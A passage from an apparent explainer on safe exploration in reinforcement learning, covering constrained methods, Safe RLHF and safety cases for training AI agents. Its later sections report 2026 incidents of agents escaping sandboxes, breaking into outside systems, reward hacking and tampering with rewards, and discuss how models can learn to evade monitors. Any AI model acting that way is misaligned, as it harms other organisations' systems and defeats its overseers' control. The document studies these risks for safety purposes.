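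Shah asked for a situation that would count under one definition but not the other. Hubinger gave none because he doubted that "accidental mistake" was a meaningful concept. The delivery robot could be in two such situations. In the first, the company stops training the robot and moves it to a new building, where it falls on a staircase it has never seen. The robot has an accident without exploring across episodes. In the second, the robot stays in the carpeted lane throughout training. It has no accidents but explores badly, because it never learns about the stone.

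In a constrained problem, Hubinger would treat the constraints as part of the objective, so choosing them is part of designing the right reward. Under his definition, only the limits on what the agent may try during training belong to safe exploration.

Alex Ray, who co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, expected the boundaries between episodes to become obsolete, since people learn throughout their lives without any, and the two kinds of exploration to merge as a result. He also expected the line between accidents and other undesirable behaviour to blur. A robot arm, for example, should avoid both crashing into a table and moving in ways that cause unnecessary wear. Ray repeated a joke that current agents learn not to run into walls by running into them millions of times, and suggested that, for now, methods that learn from less data probably also make exploration safer.

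Some research already doesn't use episodes, including Plaut and colleagues' work on asking for help. Hubinger accepted that the two kinds of exploration could merge, but thought it would still matter whether the training process rewards a given act of exploration. Suppose a robot that runs for years without a reset spends a morning testing the stone floor. The policy has an incentive to run such tests if training rewards it for the time saved later, but not if a random-number generator sent the robot there.

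### Exploring the goal

An agent can also explore to find out what its goal should be. Hubinger gives the example of a model that learned to find a green arrow when the designer wanted it to reach the end of a maze. In a larger maze, where the arrow and the end are in different places, exploring helps the model find the arrow sooner, but the model has no reason to try both destinations to see which one the designer prefers. Exploring makes it more capable without correcting its goal, which Hubinger considered the most worrying combination.

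He called exploration that reveals or corrects the goal *objective exploration*. Shah replied that an agent would do this if it were uncertain about its objective and understood the value of information. Suppose the delivery robot plans to go to the green door, but thinks there is a probability p that the company wants the parcel taken to the recipient, who is somewhere else. A wrong delivery forfeits 20 points, and asking costs 1. The expected gain from asking is

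20p − 1

At p = 0.5 this is 9 points, so the robot asks. Below p = 0.05 it does not ask, and if p is zero, it has nothing to learn from the answer.

This solution requires a sensible set of possible goals and a probability for each. Shah acknowledged that without them an agent has no proper way to explore the objective. Hubinger added that it was unclear how to build such an agent, check that it had the right kind of uncertainty, or choose the probabilities.

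ReQueST, which asks people to judge imaginary behaviour, does some objective exploration. Hubinger had described it as a way to restrain the exploration an agent does in pursuit of its current goal. Another commenter pointed out that one of its four methods for choosing questions selects behaviour on which its reward networks disagree. People's answers to those questions therefore reduce its uncertainty about what they want.

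Hubinger also asked which methods of across-episode exploration improve a model's goal and which improve only its ability to pursue the goal it has. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies the related choice of which situations an agent should train in. In one of the paper's tasks, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze.

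Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may never correct it. The proposed method instead picks mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible return. For a mouse that ignores the cheese, those are the mazes with the cheese outside the corner, so it trains on them more often.

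Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation in any mixture of the mazes it can choose from. In the cheese experiment, ordinary training produced mice that ran to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The methods based on shortfalls were all robust when only 1% did. But in a harder task with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible return badly.

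The method also needs a reliable reward in the rare mazes where the two goals conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable there, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these cases.

### Safe exploration as low regret

A commenter on Hubinger's post suggested that safe exploration might not need its own definition. An agent's regret is its total shortfall in return. If some outcomes are catastrophic enough to dominate that regret, the agent can keep it low only by avoiding them while still learning what it needs. Safe exploration would then have the same goal as learning in general.

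This works if the reward reflects the harm. If the delivery robot loses 10,000 points for a fall, each trip by the stairs adds about 389 points of regret. An epsilon-greedy robot that takes the stairs on 5% of trips adds about 19,400 points of regret per thousand trips, so a low-regret algorithm has to stop taking them.

Under the original reward, which has no penalty for falls, the more dangerous robot has the lower regret. A robot that takes the stairs a thousand times has an expected regret of zero and falls about 39 times. One that always takes the long route never falls, but has a regret of 5,270 points. Regret therefore can't show that a reward is wrong, and an agent that learns quickly under a wrong reward will start doing harm sooner.

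A proof of low regret may also be weak evidence of safety where traps exist, because most algorithms with such proofs essentially try every possible behaviour, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help*.

### Whether assuming a correct cost helps alignment

ActSafe takes its cost function as given, so its contribution to alignment depends on which of these readings is right. On the engineer's reading, it contributes wherever the cost function is correct. If the company wants no falls in training and ActSafe prevents them, the robot behaves more as its designers intend. ActSafe does nothing to prevent the upright slide, because the cost function doesn't count it.

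ActSafe can be read as mostly a contribution to competence. Its error bounds help the robot predict the results of its actions, and those predictions would be useful for almost any goal. The cost limit fits this reading less well, because the designer imposes it even where breaking it would earn more reward.

Under Hubinger's proposed definition, ActSafe contributes to safe exploration because it restricts what the agent tries during training. The person who wrote the cost function chose the objective, and any errors that person made affect every episode. The regret view leads to a similar conclusion because it also measures success against a reward and a cost that someone else supplied.

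ActSafe contributes nothing to objective exploration because it treats the cost function as certain, like the delivery robot with p = 0. It therefore has no uncertainty to resolve about whether an upright slide should count as a fall.

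## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

ActSafe and similar methods need a cost function that a designer can write down. No formula separates a language model's harmful answers from its harmless ones, so developers who want to limit the harm have to learn the cost function from people.

Most reinforcement learning vocabulary also applies to language models. The state is the user's prompt plus the answer so far, an action is the next short piece of text (a *token*), and the policy is the language model. An episode is usually one answer. In ordinary *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. Training then changes the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

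### Safe RLHF

A person who compares two answers may find one more helpful and the other less harmful, and a single preference label mixes the two judgements. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, keeps them apart. People label helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A reward model r learns from the first set of labels and a cost model c from the second. The problem is then a constrained one:

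maximise E(r(x, y)) − β D(π, π₀) subject to E(c(x, y)) ≤ d

Here x is the prompt and y the answer. D measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π₀, and β sets how much that movement counts.

Comparisons alone could not support a cost limit. They show which of two answers is worse, but adding 5 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged. People therefore also label each answer as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the loss that the cost model minimises for a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful answer:

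−log σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)) − log σ(s₁c(y₁)) − log σ(s₂c(y₂))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), and s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. Suppose both answers are safe. Costs of −1 and −3 give a loss of 0.49. Raising both costs by 2 leaves the first term alone but increases the loss to 1.75, because y₁ now has a positive cost. The labels thus pull safe answers below zero and unsafe ones above it.

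Training uses the Lagrangian method and updates the language model and the multiplier λ in turn. The cost model scores only complete answers, and a moving average of its scores serves as the estimate of expected cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, gives the update for λ as

ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α λₖ J_C

where α is a step size and J_C is the average cost, with the limit at zero. This rule keeps λ positive, but it reacts slowly when λ is small. With α = 0.1 and an average cost of 1, λ needs roughly 1,000 updates to climb from 0.01 to 1. On a physical robot, a delay like that would mean a long series of accidents.

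*BeaverTails* (2023) introduces a dataset of human preferences for safety training and reports a test of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small language model. After training, the model's answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers had lower costs. A learned cost model measured these costs, so the result would not include any kind of harm that the cost model does not detect.

The limit on average cost is also weaker here than for the delivery robot, whose trips can never cost less than zero. A very safe answer has a negative cost, which can offset the cost of an unsafe one. If 90% of answers cost −2 and 10% cost 10, the average is −0.8, so the model meets a limit of zero even though a tenth of its answers are unsafe.

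Later methods change the constraint or the way of enforcing it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several of them:

- HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on expected cost with a probabilistic guarantee that must hold with high confidence.
- RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. A constraint of this kind can reject the model in the example above, because it takes account of how often high costs occur.
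- SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, without a reinforcement learning stage.

The 2026 paper's method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model produces an answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. On the staircase, any fixed penalty above the break-even point gave a feasible policy, but not the best one.

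All of this concerns the safety of the final policy. Safe RLHF does not keep the model within the cost limit during training. This matters little for a model that only writes text, because most of the harmful answers it samples in training go to the reward and cost models and no person reads them.

### Why tools change this

An *agent* built on a language model runs programs, opens web pages and sends data to other computers, as well as writing text. During reinforcement learning, it tries many ways of doing these things to find out which ones score well. If one training episode in 10,000 includes an attempt to interfere with somebody else's system, a million episodes will include about 100 attempts. Harmful text stored on a company's own disks hurts nobody, but real intrusions would do harm long before the company released the model.

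Developers therefore train agents inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. This resembles training a robot in a simulator, but a simulated robot's movements have no physical effects, whereas a program in a sandbox runs on a real computer and can affect other computers if the isolation fails.

Training may also reward the agent for finding a way out of its environment. The agent may be able to earn a high score without doing the task as intended, which is called *reward hacking*, by tampering with the grader or finding the answers elsewhere. Rewarding this behaviour can make the agent more dangerous both during training and afterwards.

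### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their reinforcement learning after agents acted on systems outside their test environments. Only one of the incidents in the table happened during training, and the others happened during evaluations, where testers measure what an existing model can do.

| Became public | Setting | What happened | Effect on training |
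| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's own evaluations | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| July and August 2026 | Evaluations in outside organisations' environments | Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions on real systems | Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
| September 2026 | An OpenAI training run | An agent reached the internet and contacted an outside chatbot | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days |

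In August, OpenAI announced its first pause, which covered the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that a coming model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. The company also expanded its monitoring, which took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

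The September incident took place in an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep off the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI said it had contained the incident. It then had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside.

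OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after repairs and without internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further vulnerabilities from a pilot review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

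Anthropic paused reinforcement learning in response to evaluation incidents and used the time to build a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a training environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

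The same post describes problems that did arise in training, months before the pause. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, such as broken tasks or tasks the model could cheat on. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated checks as false alarms.

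Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed reward hacking, to find out what such faults can do. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to its real incidents but does not consider them the only cause. The experiment shows that these faults can produce such behaviour, but not how much they contributed to the real incidents, where the models had also received false information about their internet access.

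Both companies have since slowed other work. OpenAI held back a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, by six weeks for its new advanced models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the delay as independent of any security incident. It also reports that OpenAI complained that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not tell whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

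### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and describes a safety case as an argument about whether to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It counts training as part of development, so training can need a safety case too.

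On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines entitled "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". They apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, so they are a requirement on the learning phase. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* report the main demands:

- *Before the run:* the developer writes a safety case. The head of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist are among those who review it, and each reviewer can veto the run.
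- *Alignment:* people and AI agents check the training data for tasks that reward cheating, and graders penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Developers measure whether the model recognises that it is in a test, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- *Containment:* the developer strengthens the sandbox and has models attack it repeatedly to find gaps.
- *Monitoring:* a live system looks for misaligned actions. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
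- *Afterwards:* tamper-proof records help investigators, and the developer can trace any other uses of a misaligned model's output, such as grading or producing data for another model.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The company is still putting the guidelines into practice, and they do not prove that any particular run is safe.

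Critics differ over how much harm a safety case should allow. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes Sean Heelan's view that a company should train only if it can guarantee no interference with public infrastructure or other businesses. As a constraint, this is a limit of zero on every run. Thezvi would accept some expected damage if it were bounded and OpenAI could and did pay for it, which is closer to a limit on average cost. He adds that this reasoning fails if the damage is unbounded, since a single event could then outweigh any number of harmless runs.

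He also wants an attempt to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which would give investigators more data. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a developer who counts only successes records one incident instead of a hundred.

### Is there a safe starting policy?

Methods such as ActSafe begin with a policy that the designer knows to be within the limit. An AI developer also begins with an existing model and can test it before reinforcement learning starts. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on sandboxing and security. The starting policy is therefore safe only while the sandbox contains it.

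Tests of a language model provide weaker evidence than measurements of a physical system, because the model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment as severe as its evaluation incidents revealed.

A safe initial policy would also be little evidence that later policies are safe. ActSafe certifies each new policy before the agent follows it. Language-model training typically has no such step, and each slightly different policy is used on the next tasks immediately after the update. The term β D(π, π₀) discourages large changes, but a small change can still be dangerous. Suppose the reference model takes a destructive action at some decision with probability one in a million, and the trained model takes it with probability one in a thousand. The action is now a thousand times more likely, but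 this difference adds only about 0.006 to D for that decision.

Developers can go back to an earlier version of the model, as Anthropic did in February. This restores the policy but does not undo anything the agent has done to another organisation's computers. Returnability in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense would also require the agent to return the outside world to a safe state.

### Is there a model with error bounds?

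Safe exploration in continuous problems relies on smooth dynamics, which computer systems don't have. Two commands that differ by one character can have completely different effects, and a small fault in one program can give access to many others. A Gaussian process fitted to harmless commands therefore could not bound the effect of the next command.

A sandbox is closer to a shield, whose guarantee depends on a correct model of what can happen. For a sandbox, that model is the developer's understanding of every connection between the agent and the outside world. OpenAI found through testing in September that its own understanding had been wrong in many places.

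Such testing finds faults but only loosely bounds the risk from those that remain. Suppose 3,000 attempts to escape all fail. By the reasoning behind the delivery robot's 299 trips, the company can be 95% confident that at most about one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If a training run includes a million similar attempts, up to about 1,000 escapes would be consistent with the test. Even this bound assumes that attempts in training resemble those in the test, and they may not, because the model becomes more capable as it trains and may find routes the testers missed.

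Cutting off an agent's internet access makes training safer without requiring a better model of the agent, because it rules out whole classes of outcomes. In the same way, a locked gate keeps a delivery robot off the stairs however badly it steers. However, the agent can no longer practise on the live internet.

### Can the developer evaluate the cost before the agent acts?

Part of the cost can be written as a rule, such as "no connection may leave this environment", which is precise enough for a network control to enforce in advance. In its evaluations, Anthropic also uses a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This classifier is a safety filter, but it is learned and its error rate is unknown.

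Other parts arrive only afterwards, as in September, when the alert came after the agent had reached the internet. An agent that takes one action per second would take 1,080 actions in the 18 minutes before human review began. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, the monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Such monitoring can limit the damage from a violation, but safe exploration aims to prevent the violation.

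People often have to use judgement to decide whether an agent has exceeded the scope of its task. Installing the same software may be necessary for one job and unacceptable in another. A rule strict enough to forbid every doubtful action would also forbid much useful work.

The analogy fails most clearly over whether training should use all of the cost. In constrained reinforcement learning, training uses the cost to change the policy, and a more accurate cost is always useful. Developers of language models have a reason to withhold some of the cost from training. If training penalises every alert from a monitor, the model can learn to behave well, but it can also learn to avoid alerts, as the Road Runner agent learned to die where its Blocker did not intervene. Anthropic therefore modified its training classifier to avoid rewarding evasion, and under OpenAI's guidelines, automated graders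 do not see the model's written reasoning. Withholding a signal helps keep the monitor reliable, but training then cannot use that signal to reduce the behaviour the monitor detects.
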